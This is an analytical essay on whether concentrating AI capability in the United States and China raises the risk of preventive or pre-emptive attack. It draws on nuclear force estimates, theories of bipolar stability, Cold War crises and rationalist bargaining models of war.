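# Stability and the risk of pre-emption between the United States and China as AI capability concentrates

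## What deterrence, stability and pre-emption mean between the United States and China

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each is gathering the chips, electricity, minerals and allies needed for further progress. They are also nuclear-armed rivals with a long-running dispute over Taiwan. Strategists call relations between such powers stable when neither sees an advantage in attacking the other, even in a crisis. AI puts that stability in doubt, because some of the people building it expect it to give a very large military advantage to whoever gets furthest first.

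Suppose intelligence officials in Washington or Beijing tell their leader that the other country is six months from an AI system that would make it unbeatable. The system might locate hidden submarines, break into command networks or design weapons faster than any human laboratory. The officials may be wrong about the date or about what the system will do. The leader can wait to find out, at the risk of permanent subordination, or attack the rival's data centres while that still seems possible. An attack could start a war with a nuclear power over a system that might never have worked.

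A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others and to keep that position. It might come from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, or from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that many leaders of the main AI companies expect models to keep improving with scale, which could bring superintelligence within three to five years. Other researchers are more sceptical.

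The leader in the scenario would act on a belief about the technology, and that belief could be false. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) emphasizes this point. One contributor, Karl Mueller, distinguishes what AI can do from what decision-makers expect it to do, and argues that stability depends on their expectations. Fear that a rival was close to building an AI system that could disarm a nuclear power could be enough to provoke an attack, even if no such system were possible.

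### Pre-emptive and preventive attack

A government attacks pre-emptively when it believes the other side is about to attack. The usual example is Israel's air assault on Egypt on 5 June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israeli leaders expected war, and their air force destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft on the ground. Historians still argue over whether Egypt would have attacked.

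A government attacks preventively when it expects the balance of power to shift against it and prefers to fight now. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a nuclear reactor under construction near Baghdad. Iraq was in no position to attack anyone with the reactor, but the Israeli government feared it might lead to a bomb years later.

Pre-emptive and preventive attacks rest on different evidence. A government considering pre-emption can look for troops at the border or fuel going into missiles, and events will show within days whether it read the signs correctly. Prevention rests on a forecast about the years ahead, and attacking removes the chance to learn whether the forecast was right. Many international lawyers accept a narrow right to strike first against an imminent attack, but few extend it to dangers years away.

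Writers on AI mostly use "pre-emption" to mean preventive attack. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), lists "preemption" beside race dynamics among the things that competition for computing power could influence. The danger there is a future shift in power, not an imminent attack. The leader in the opening scenario is also weighing a preventive attack, because of what theorists call a commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its greater strength later. The distinction between prevention and pre-emption is less clear if the leader also believes that the rival would strike as soon as its system was ready. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, describes this case when he warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thinks a rival can soon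 neutralise its nuclear deterrent.

### Deterrence and two kinds of stability

Deterrence means keeping a rival from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. A government can deter by punishment, which means threatening retaliation that would outweigh any gain, or by denial, which means making an attack unlikely to succeed.

Mueller applies deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment to the protection of an AI programme. Denial would mean hardening and concealing the facilities, and spreading the work across sites so that it survives the loss of one. Punishment would mean threatening to retaliate, which Mueller sees as difficult when the attacker can't be identified. Everyone would know who had fired a missile at a data centre, but a government might never be able to prove who was behind a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Mueller adds a third instrument,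 inducement, in which a state offers openness or shared technology so that its rival prefers the status quo to an attack.

Between nuclear powers, deterrence by punishment depends on second-strike capability, the ability to survive a first strike and retaliate with devastating effect. Submarines are the classic means because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy. But Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, the nuclear chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, note that modern submarine missiles can also unsettle a rival, because a submarine close to its coast can hit targets much faster than a missile launched from another continent.

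When both sides have secure second-strike forces, neither gains by striking first during a crisis, a condition called crisis stability. Suppose a government expects a loss of *A* if it strikes first and a larger loss of *B* if the enemy does, and puts the chance of an enemy strike at *p*. If peace brings no loss, the expected loss from waiting is *p* × *B*, so striking first looks better only when *p* is greater than *A*/*B*. Against a rival with a secure second strike, *A* is almost as large as *B*. If the losses are 90 and 100, a leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure of an enemy attack before striking first. If a first strike could disarm the rival, *A* might fall to 10, and the threshold would fall to 10 per cent. Each side can also make this calculation for the other, so a fall in *A* on one side raises the other's estimate of *p*.

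Weapons sometimes change these numbers even when nobody's intentions change. Suppose two states each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires all its missiles would still leave 50 enemy missiles intact. If each carries ten, the attacker can cover all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. Kristensen and Korda write that multiple warheads of this type are widely regarded as among the most destabilising developments in nuclear strategy, since leaders in a crisis may feel pressure to launch before they lose their missiles. The United States now puts a single warhead on each of its land-based intercontinental missiles. China has put several on some of its older silo missiles and its mobile ones, but apparently not on those in its three new silo fields.

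Arms-race stability concerns the years between crises. It holds when neither side expects to gain much by building more weapons or fears much from the other side doing so. A measure that helps one kind of stability can harm the other. When China digs silos so that more of its missiles would survive an attack, it strengthens its second strike, but planners in Washington see a larger Chinese force and consider enlarging their own.

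AI could disturb both. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made as much progress as it would have in a century at the old rate, and submarines designed to stay hidden for decades might be easy to find before the last of them first goes to sea. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows how a lead in AI could become a military danger by exposing the hidden forces that keep *A* close to *B*. AI also makes an arms race harder to measure. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that AI's civilian and military uses often look identical, so an inspector could not tell them apart without intruding on a country's military and economic secrets.

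### The nuclear forces of the two states

Kristensen and Korda estimate the two arsenals as they stood in January 2026. The count of Chinese intercontinental launchers below excludes 300 launchers for the shorter-range DF-26 missile.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 620 |
| of which deployed on missiles or at bases | 1,770 | about 34 |
| of which in storage | 1,930 | 586 |
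| Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement | 1,342 | none reported |
| Land-based intercontinental launchers | 400 | 475 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
| Warheads assigned to submarine missiles | 1,895 | 72 |
| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 20 |

The Chinese figures are less certain, especially the count of 34 deployed warheads, which is based partly on private remarks by American officials. Other counts are similar. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China had about 600 warheads in July, with more in production. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* gives official American figures of 3,748 warheads in the United States stockpile in September 2023 and, for China, a Pentagon estimate in the low 600s through 2024. The Pentagon still expects China to pass 1,000 by 2030. SIPRI's estimate for 2025 shows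 an increase of only 20 warheads, and China would need to add about 76 a year to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030.

The United States therefore has about six times as many usable warheads. But deterrence by punishment requires only that enough warheads survive an attack to retaliate. An American president could not count on destroying 95 per cent of the Chinese stockpile, and even that would leave about 31 warheads. More than three-quarters of the stockpile is for missiles of intercontinental range, and most of the newer warheads on those missiles probably have yields of several hundred kilotons, compared with about 15 for the Hiroshima bomb.

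Beijing's weak point is readiness. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles, which lowers the risk of an accidental launch but makes a surprise attack more likely to succeed. That practice is changing. According to the Pentagon assessments that Kristensen and Korda cite, Chinese submarines now patrol almost continuously, China has loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos, and its warning satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. China appears to be aiming for "early warning counterstrike", in which it would launch its missiles before the enemy's arrived. This would protect the missiles but leave very little time to recognise a false alarm. China's government continues to reaffirm its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, most recently in a November 2025 white paper.

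A conventional attack could also hit China's nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and SIPRI assigns a nuclear role to about a third of the launchers. American strikes on DF-26 units in a conventional war might destroy part of China's nuclear deterrent unintentionally, and Chinese commanders would have to guess whether the United States had meant to do so.

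No treaty limits either country's nuclear forces. New START, which capped American and Russian deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 each, expired on 5 February 2026, and China has never accepted a ceiling. When Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they reaffirmed, according to the White House, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Kang, in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, reports a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks and a proposal by Xi for a crisis-communication mechanism, but no arms-control agreement. China still wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts before it discusses limits. Analysts in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) thought the meeting was unlikely to change the disputes over trade and AI.

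### What goes into frontier AI

The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, come from an industrial process that depends on a few inputs. Segal names computing power, chips, data centres, energy infrastructure and talent. Minerals and capital are also needed.

Developers build a model by running an enormous number of calculations over text, images and other data, and each use of the model takes more. The processing power for both is called compute. Pruet and colleagues estimate that the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much compute to build as the largest of 2010, and that the United States has over five million specialised chips at work on AI. Newer models also do better when they use more compute on a question before answering, so a country that obtained a rival's finished model would still need a great deal of hardware to get the full benefit from it.

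Very few companies produce the chips. American firms, mainly Nvidia, design most of the advanced ones. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them and depends on lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch firm, can supply. Data centres house thousands of chips and need roughly as much electricity as a city. Chips, cables, magnets and power equipment require minerals such as gallium, copper and rare earths, and China dominates the refining of several of them. Few people know how to train frontier models. Segal notes that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented. The money comes mainly from companies. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while Washington planned to spend about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

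States can form blocs around the inputs to AI because most of these inputs are physical objects with few suppliers, and new suppliers take years to appear. A government can license the export of a chip or refuse to, and can offer an ally electricity, capital or ore in exchange for access. It has much less control over an idea in a published paper. A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and can withhold to coerce others. A resource-based bloc is a group of states with shared access to such inputs. Capability concentration means that very few states or firms hold most frontier AI and the resources behind it. The United States and China do so today, and in May 2025 they had about 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing clusters by performance. The European Union, the Gulf states, India, Japan and South Korea hope to secure part of the supply chain, but Segal doubts that they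 can catch up if costs keep rising.

AI's reliance on physical infrastructure makes it a possible target, since a large data centre stays in one place and satellites can photograph it. How far compute will determine national power is unsettled, and Pruet and colleagues list it among their main uncertainties.

### Four positions on the rivalry

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what they imply. Those who expect stable blocs think that two powers with their own resources and secure nuclear forces would have little reason to fight and strong reasons not to. Those who expect an attack out of fear think that the trailing power would strike while it still could if its rival neared a decisive AI lead. Advocates of deterrence by sabotage, best known through the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), want each power to expect that its AI projects would be crippled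 if it sought AI dominance. Advocates of restraint want both governments to limit the race, reassure each other and make their societies harder to cripple, so that neither sees an attack as its safest choice.

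## The case that two self-sufficient blocs would keep the peace

People who expect two blocs to be stable are taking a side in an old dispute over whether the world is safer with two great powers (a bipolar system) or with three or more (a multipolar one). Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, made the best-known case for two in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964), when the two were the United States and the Soviet Union. Segal calls AI "currently bipolar", and counts forty notable models from the United States in 2024, fifteen from China and three from Europe.

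Segal does not claim that two self-sufficient blocs will keep the peace. The argument that they might combines Waltz's work on how two powers watch each other, later scholarship on spheres of influence and equal strength, and histories of the Cold War. Most of these writers were discussing armies and missiles, decades before frontier AI, and some of their reasoning does not apply to AI.

### One rival to watch

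A government with several possible enemies must judge the strength and resolve of each and guess who will side with whom. In July 1914 German leaders wrongly hoped that Britain would stay out of a European war. A government with one serious rival has fewer guesses to make. Waltz (2000) restated his argument that uncertainty about relative strength multiplies as the number of powers grows, and that the cohesion of a coalition is hard to estimate.

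*Back to the Future* (Mearsheimer 1990) argues that having only two great powers helped keep the Cold War peaceful, and predicts that Europe will become more dangerous now that it is over. One reason is that fewer pairs of great powers could go to war. With *n* great powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such pairs, which makes one pair for two powers, three for three and ten for five. Mearsheimer also argues that among several powers, two can gang up on a third, and threatened states often leave the burden of resisting to one another. In a bipolar system the weaker power has no ally big enough to rescue it, so it has to build up its own strength, which it controls far better than it could control an ally. He also expects two long-term rivals to learn where the other will not yield, which is harder when alliances keep shifting.

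These arguments carry over to AI fairly easily. China has no third AI power to lean on, so it has to develop its own chips and models. American and Chinese intelligence agencies each have one main foreign programme to follow, and part of it is public. An article in Vision of Humanity, published by the Institute for Economics and Peace, contrasts the secrecy of Cold War weapons work with AI developers' habit of publishing papers and open models.

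But unreleased systems would matter most in a crisis. Segal points out that the companies hold most of the knowledge about new models' strengths and weaknesses, and that they understand the technology better than their regulators do. Waltz could assume that the Pentagon knew what American missiles would do, but a president in an AI crisis might be unsure about American systems as well as Chinese ones.

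### Supplies, spheres and equal strength

A bloc with its own chips, energy and minerals has little reason to seize anyone else's. An embargo also cannot drive it to a desperate attack, as happened with Japan in 1941 after the United States cut off its oil. In his 1986 article "The Long Peace", the historian John Lewis Gaddis counted the economic independence of the United States and the Soviet Union among the reasons they had not fought during the Cold War, because two countries that hardly needed each other had less to quarrel about. This argument runs against the common belief that trade makes peace.

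Recognised spheres of influence, regions where other powers accept that one power's wishes will prevail, would reduce contact further. Etzioni (2015) examined China, Russia and the United States and concluded that spheres promote deterrence and lower the overall risk of war. Law & Liberty's *The Limits of American Power* recommends respecting them to avert "a war of annihilation". The reasoning is that forces that never meet cannot clash by accident, and that leaders who know where the boundary lies also know which moves will meet resistance. In AI, one group of countries might use American chips, models and cloud services and another Chinese ones, with neither power's companies inside the other's networks.

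This arrangement harms the countries inside a sphere of influence. In 1956 Soviet troops crushed an uprising in Hungary and killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and the United States did not intervene. Mearsheimer acknowledges that Eastern Europeans suffered greatly under Soviet occupation, but he sets that aside to focus on war.

Finally, the argument relies on the two blocs being about equally strong. Mearsheimer holds that the ratio of power between the two strongest states affects the risk of war more than any other, and that near-equality lowers the risk because neither side can expect to win. If American and Chinese AI systems found much the same software flaws and helped design much the same weapons, an attack would bring little gain, and neither government would fear falling behind.

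The argument needs each side's AI programme and weapons to be able to survive an attack, as well as being equal to the other's. The two states in the earlier silo example are exactly equal, yet once each missile carries ten warheads, either state could disarm the other by firing first. Equality removes much of the motive for a preventive attack but leaves the temptation to pre-empt. Two equally good AI programmes, each housed in a few exposed data centres, might be in the same position as those silos.

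### What would have to be true

To be self-sufficient, each bloc would have to be able to build frontier AI without the other's permission, and at present neither can do so entirely. Vision of Humanity, drawing on an analysis in *Forbes*, finds that no country is independent in all the inputs to AI. The United States and China lead because they are strong in every input, but each still depends on other countries for something. The years before the two blocs become self-sufficient, if they do, may be more dangerous than the years after. A government that controls an input its rival needs, and expects the rival to stop needing it soon, has a reason to use that control while it still works.

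Neither bloc could threaten what the other regards as its core, meaning its homeland, political regime and nuclear forces. Taiwan is the obvious difficulty. Beijing claims the island, which is about 130 kilometres from the mainland at its closest point, as Chinese territory. Washington arms it, and the companies that design America's most advanced chips rely on its factories. Drawing a line between an American and a Chinese sphere anywhere near Taiwan would require one government to give up something it has refused to give up for more than seventy years.

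The argument also assumes that neither side's capability jumps suddenly. When Mearsheimer calls a bipolar balance efficient, he has in mind a weaker power that sees a gap opening and spends several years closing it. If a lead in AI could become decisive within months, the weaker power would not have that much time. He also notes that even a real balance does not guarantee deterrence, because an army sometimes finds a strategy that wins without superior numbers, as Germany did against France in 1940.

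### The Cold War blocs and their crises

The Cold War is the closest thing to a test of the argument. In 1949 the Soviet Union and its allies founded Comecon, a council that tied the economies of Eastern Europe to the Soviet one. That year the United States and its allies created CoCom, a committee that listed the weapons, industrial equipment and later computers its members would not sell to communist countries. The Soviet bloc had its own oil, coal and most of the metals it needed, and trade between the two camps was small.

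The two superpowers never went to war with each other, although Soviet pilots secretly flew against American ones over Korea. Mearsheimer estimates that some 50 million Europeans died in the two world wars and probably no more than 15,000 in the two European conflicts between 1945 and 1990. In a passage reprinted in International Policy Digest, Gaddis called the postwar decades "the longest period of stability in relations among the great powers" of the century. He did not think anyone had planned it, and an essay in Foreign Affairs quotes his remark that the nations of the time had "lucked into" their system. The essay credits the stand-off, rather than liberal institutions, for the peace.

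He also conceded that the word "peace" was a stretch. E-International Relations notes that he was describing the stability of the system during a period of many long and devastating limited wars. In one of them, China sent its army into North Korea in the autumn of 1950 as American troops approached the Chinese border, and Chinese and American soldiers fought each other until July 1953. China then belonged to the Soviet bloc. A bipolar world did not prevent a war between the two countries that now lead in AI, though it may have helped to keep the war inside Korea.

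Forty-five years without a superpower war is also less conclusive than it sounds. Even with a 2 per cent chance of war every year, the chance of avoiding one for all 45 years would have been about 40 per cent. The crises are better evidence of how close the two sides came to war.

West Berlin was an American, British and French outpost about 160 kilometres inside the Soviet zone of Germany. Soviet forces blockaded it in June 1948, and Western aircraft supplied it for most of a year. In 1958 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western garrisons leave. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, and that October American and Soviet tanks faced each other across a street crossing for about sixteen hours before both sides withdrew. The city never produced another crisis as serious. The wall imprisoned the people of East Berlin, and it also settled the boundary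 between the Soviet and Western spheres.

In the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union each had a single main rival to study, and each misjudged the other badly. On 19 September 1962 American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, but the first had already arrived. After a spy plane photographed the launch sites in October, President Kennedy chose a naval blockade over the air strike that his military advisers wanted. The advisers did not know that Soviet troops on the island had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons to resist an invasion. Khrushchev had expected to finish installing the missiles before the Americans noticed, and had expected the Americans to accept them afterward. He withdrew the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey.

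Cuba fits other parts of the argument better, because the Soviet missiles intruded on the American sphere and came from the weaker power. The United States had more than 25,000 nuclear warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 3,300, very few of them on missiles that could reach America from Soviet soil. Khrushchev was partly trying to close that gap cheaply. One would expect this from Mearsheimer's view of inequality, except that he worries mostly about the strong becoming hard to deter, and here the weaker side took the risk.

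By 1983 the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals were roughly comparable, both sides could retaliate from submarines, and the division of Europe was more than three decades old. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people aboard. The United States was about to station missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet targets within minutes. Since 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been instructing its officers abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. In early November NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Soviet commanders put nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The American general Leonard Perroots learned of this and decided not to raise the alert of his own forces. A review for the White House concluded in 1990 that the United States might have unintentionally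 put relations "on a hair trigger". Some historians doubt that the leaders in Moscow ever believed an attack was imminent.

Of the three, Able Archer most resembles the danger that people fear from AI. No city or island was in dispute, and bipolar theory regards the conditions as favourable. But the Soviet leaders were afraid because warning times were short and they believed the balance was moving against them. According to the 1990 review, the KGB was using a computer model to score Soviet strength as a share of American strength, and the score had fallen to 45 per cent by 1984.

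Gaddis thought that the superpowers had learned to manage such dangers. According to a review of his essays, *The Long Peace, by John Lewis Gaddis*, they had gradually developed a set of "rules" for their rivalry. These included respecting each other's sphere of influence, avoiding direct combat and not trying to overthrow the other side's leadership. Gaddis also credited reconnaissance satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles. The United States and China have fewer such rules, and satellites cannot photograph the models running inside data centres.

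The timing of Cold War crises counts against the claim that self-sufficiency keeps the peace. The Berlin and Cuba crises came when the two sides' economies were most separate. In the 1970s, when the Soviet Union bought American grain and piped gas to West Germany, Europe was calm. Mearsheimer sees no East–West crisis there after 1963, though this leaves out Able Archer. Trade may not explain the calm, because both sides were also acquiring missile submarines in those years, but separate trading systems do not explain it either.

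### Whether more powers would be safer

Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued the opposite in the same year as Waltz's article. They defined stability broadly, as a condition in which no nation becomes dominant, most survive and no large war occurs. They thought more powers make a system more stable, partly because enemies on one issue become allies on another, so no two states have only reasons to be hostile. They also thought governments have to divide their attention. With *n* powers, each can give any other an average of 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention, which is all of it in a world of two, half in a world of three and a quarter in a world of five. If an arms race takes hold only when a government gives a rival, say, 30 per cent of its attention, arms races should be rare in a world of five powers.

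In Deutsch and Singer's model, multipolar systems also destroy themselves in the long run, though more slowly than tight bipolar ones. They hoped that a move towards more powers, with the spread of nuclear weapons held in check, would allow time for something better.

Waltz concluded instead that divided attention leads to mistakes. Mearsheimer's count of pairs does not settle the disagreement, because it assumes that each pair is equally dangerous. Suppose a lone pair of rivals runs a 2 per cent risk of war each year. Five powers form ten pairs, so a world of five would be just as safe if each pair's annual risk were about 0.2 per cent. Deutsch and Singer's argument amounts to a claim that the risk per pair falls at least that fast as the number of powers grows.

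Wayman, in *Bipolarity and War*, found that the two sides of the debate were partly talking about different things. Power can be concentrated in two states, which he calls power bipolarity. Countries can also gather into two hostile camps with few neutrals, which he calls cluster bipolarity. He measured both among the great powers at roughly five-year intervals from 1815 to 1965, using estimates of national capability and alliance records. He found almost no correlation between them. Europe in the Second World War had two camps but more than two major powers. In the early 1970s there were still two superpowers, but the camps had loosened.

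Bipolarity of capabilities and bipolarity of alliances went with different results. Three-quarters of the wars among great powers were small when the two strongest states held more than half of the great powers' capabilities, and three-quarters were large, including both world wars, when they held less than half. Wars were no rarer when capabilities were concentrated, since the less concentrated periods took up 34 per cent of the time and saw 27 per cent of the wars. In the twentieth century, shifts towards looser alliances were followed by less war (a correlation of −0.56), and alliances were most bipolar just before the First World War and during the Cold War. In the nineteenth century, shifts towards looser alliances were followed by more war.

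Wayman warns that these correlations do not establish causes, since states that expect a war also change their alliances. There are also few large wars to study, and the data stop in 1965. Still, his distinction exposes a tension in the case for two self-sufficient blocs. Its supporters want the restraint that comes from having two dominant powers, but building the blocs also draws other countries into two camps, and that kind of bipolarity preceded war in his twentieth-century data. Neutral countries can carry messages or host talks, as France did when American and North Vietnamese negotiators met in Paris in 1968. Vision of Humanity finds that France, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore all buy AI hardware and tools from the leaders while developing their own models, and it sees a possible new non-aligned movement in India, Kenya and Brazil. Wayman's findings suggest that an American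 or Chinese policy that forced such countries to choose sides might make the rivalry more dangerous.

Scholars disagree on which historical cases count as bipolar. Mearsheimer names Athens and Sparta, and Rome and Carthage, as apparently bipolar systems that were warlike. Wayman treats the system of Athens and Sparta as multipolar, because each needed allies so badly that a quarrel between Corcyra and Corinth drew both into war. Mearsheimer admits that no study offers conclusive evidence and that his case rests "chiefly on deduction". Europe was always multipolar before 1945, so it had no earlier bipolar period to compare with the Cold War.

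### Whether nuclear weapons kept the peace

Nuclear weapons are the most serious rival explanation for the long peace. Mearsheimer lists them beside bipolarity and rough equality as a separate cause, and says that nobody can state precisely how much each contributed. A nuclear force that can survive an attack protects even the weaker side. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to copy IBM's computers, and its industry stayed years behind the American one for the rest of the Cold War. No war followed, although the gap was large and computers had obvious military uses.

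International Policy Digest objects that the peace also outlasted the blocs. Comecon and the Soviet Union both dissolved in 1991, and no great powers have fought each other since. This counts against any theory in which peace requires two blocs. It counts less heavily against Waltz's comparison of two powers with several, because for some years after 1991 there was only one. Nuclear weapons are another possible explanation, since they remained throughout. They have not prevented every war between states that have them, since India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, but that war stayed small. In *"Pax Americana" Is a Myth*, John Mueller (2020) credits neither blocs nor bombs. He thinks that people have grown averse to international war, and that fears about a rising China are overdrawn.

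In *The New Cold War*, Brands and Gaddis count growing bipolarity among the parallels between the US-China rivalry and the Cold War. They add that some long rivalries became wars and others did not, and that "no law guarantees either outcome". If nuclear weapons were the main reason the superpowers avoided war, then dividing the world's chips and minerals between two self-sufficient blocs would add little safety, and peace would depend on whether both sides' nuclear forces stayed secure against AI.

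## The case that concentrated AI capability invites an attack

Two blocs that are equal today may still fight if one expects the equality to end. The fear of an attack over AI is based on a theory of why states go to war even when a deal would leave both better off.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning it in a war, and each would suffer losses of 20 in the fighting. Each can therefore expect 30 from a war, so both would do better with any division that gave each more than 30. The American political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why sensible leaders would fail to reach such a deal, and gave two main answers.

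Secrecy can keep rivals from reaching a compromise that would avoid war. A government knows its own strength better than its rival does, and has reasons to bluff about it. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were confident that they could beat Japan and would not compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even if Japan attacked at once. Japan's leaders could not correct the Russians' view, because an announcement would not have been believed and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack. A government with a powerful unreleased AI system would face the same difficulty in convincing a rival of its strength.

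The other answer is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, describes a rising state that would like to guarantee it will not exploit its future strength, and a declining state that would like to accept. Both prefer the guarantee to a costly war, but both know it will be worthless once the rising state dominates, because no court can enforce it. Fearon adds that the declining state may go to war even if it does not expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace it would have to accept.

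A first-strike advantage creates a similar difficulty during a crisis. Fearon imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than fight a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to leave him alone. Suppose a state wins with a probability of 0.7 if it strikes first and 0.3 if its rival does, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.15 of the stake by fighting. Attacking first is then worth 0.55 of the stake to either state, and no division can give both that much. If the losses were 0.25, attacking first would be worth 0.45, and both would prefer an even split. Fearon doubted that this temptation has started many wars by itself.

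*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) showed that preventive and pre-emptive wars share a mechanism, in which a large and rapid shift in power makes peace unenforceable. A government that holds back in a crisis gives its rival the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. The mechanism also operates when states bargain over a source of strength, as with Czechoslovakia in 1938, because each concession weakens the state that makes it. Advanced chips are a plausible modern example of such a source.

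Better intelligence does not necessarily make war less likely. Powell points out that British leaders became more willing to fight as they grew surer of what Hitler wanted.

### A worked example

Suppose that a declining state and a rising one divide a stake worth 1 every year. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that 1 next year is worth 0.9 today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. If they go to war, the winner takes the whole stake every year from then on, and each side loses *c* by fighting. Today each has a 0.5 chance of winning, so the declining state can expect 5 − *c* from attacking now.

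Now suppose that the rising state's chance of winning will jump to 0.8 next year. A war would then be worth only 0.2 × 10 − *c*, or 2 − *c*, to the declining state, and the rising state would have no reason to offer it more than that. If *c* is greater than 2, the rising state would keep the whole stake and the declining state would get nothing. The most the rising state can offer for peace today is this year's entire stake, worth 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × (2 − *c*) to the declining state, or 1 when *c* is greater than 2.

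If the shift instead comes in six annual steps of 0.05, the declining state still has a 0.45 chance of winning next year. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × (4.5 − *c*).

| Cost of war, *c* | Attack now | Wait, if the rival's chance jumps to 0.8 | Wait, if it rises by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.8 | 5.05 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 | 4.15 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 2.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 |
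| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

When it faces the jump, the state attacks unless its losses from fighting would exceed about 4, which is 40 per cent of the value of the whole stake. Without the rule that offers cannot fall below zero, the state would attack at any level of losses up to 22, more than twice the value of the stake.

With steps of 0.05, the declining state never attacks, even if war brings no losses. Fighting now is worth 5 to it, and next year's settlement is worth 4.05 today, so the rising state must concede 0.95 this year to make up the difference, and it has 1 to give. Each later step requires a smaller concession. With the jump, the rising state would have to concede 3.2, which is more than it has.

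The speed of the steps matters as well as their size. If the six steps took six months, the rising state would have only one month's share to hand over before each shift. A discount factor of 0.9 a year is about 0.99 a month, which makes the stream worth 100 monthly shares, and the declining state would lose about 5 of them in the first step alone. It would attack unless the damage it suffered from war equalled nearly half the value of the stake.

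This assumes that the rising state bargains as hard as it can and keeps everything that both sides save by avoiding war. Powell's test predicts war in fewer cases because it counts the most that the rising state could credibly promise, including its own savings. War is then certain only if the rising state's gain in strength from one period to the next exceeds the total that both sides save by avoiding war. In the example this means 0.9 × (8 − *c*) − (5 − *c*) > 10 − 2 × (5 − *c*), which holds when war costs each side less than about 1.2. If the cost is between 1.2 and 4, peace depends on how the two states share the savings.

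Powell also gives a rule for very patient states. If fighting destroys a fraction *d* of the stake, a shift of Δ in the chance of winning leads to war when Δ × (1 − *d*) is greater than *d*. A shift of 0.3 therefore leads to war only if fighting would destroy less than about 23 per cent of the stake. If fighting would destroy half the stake or more, no shift is large enough to cause war.

This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the United States and China to fight over AI, because a nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what either country values. A leader who accepted the model would attack only if they believed that the strike would stay limited, or that life under the rival's domination would be almost as bad as nuclear war.

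### Declining powers and major wars

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes a historical version of this argument in *The Origins of Major War* (2000). He claims that the states that start major wars are usually dominant military powers that expect a deep and inevitable decline. His central case is Germany in 1914. It had the strongest army in Europe, but its leaders feared that Russia, with a much larger population and a growing railway network, would be too strong for them within a few years. Copeland argues that they accepted war that summer because they expected to do worse in a later one.

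Copeland's theory also weakens the case for two stable blocs. He argues that among several great powers, a declining state will risk a major war only if it is much stronger than any other, because it may face a coalition. With only two great powers, it has one opponent to beat, so it may risk war even if it is merely equal or somewhat weaker. Mearsheimer thought a world of two powers was safer because fewer pairs could fight, but Copeland's theory implies that the one remaining pair has less to deter it from war.

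He does not think that decline always leads to a deliberate attack. A government may first adopt harder policies or provoke a crisis to stop its decline, accepting some risk that events will get out of control. He reads the American response to the Soviet missiles in Cuba as such an attempt to prevent a sudden loss of relative strength.

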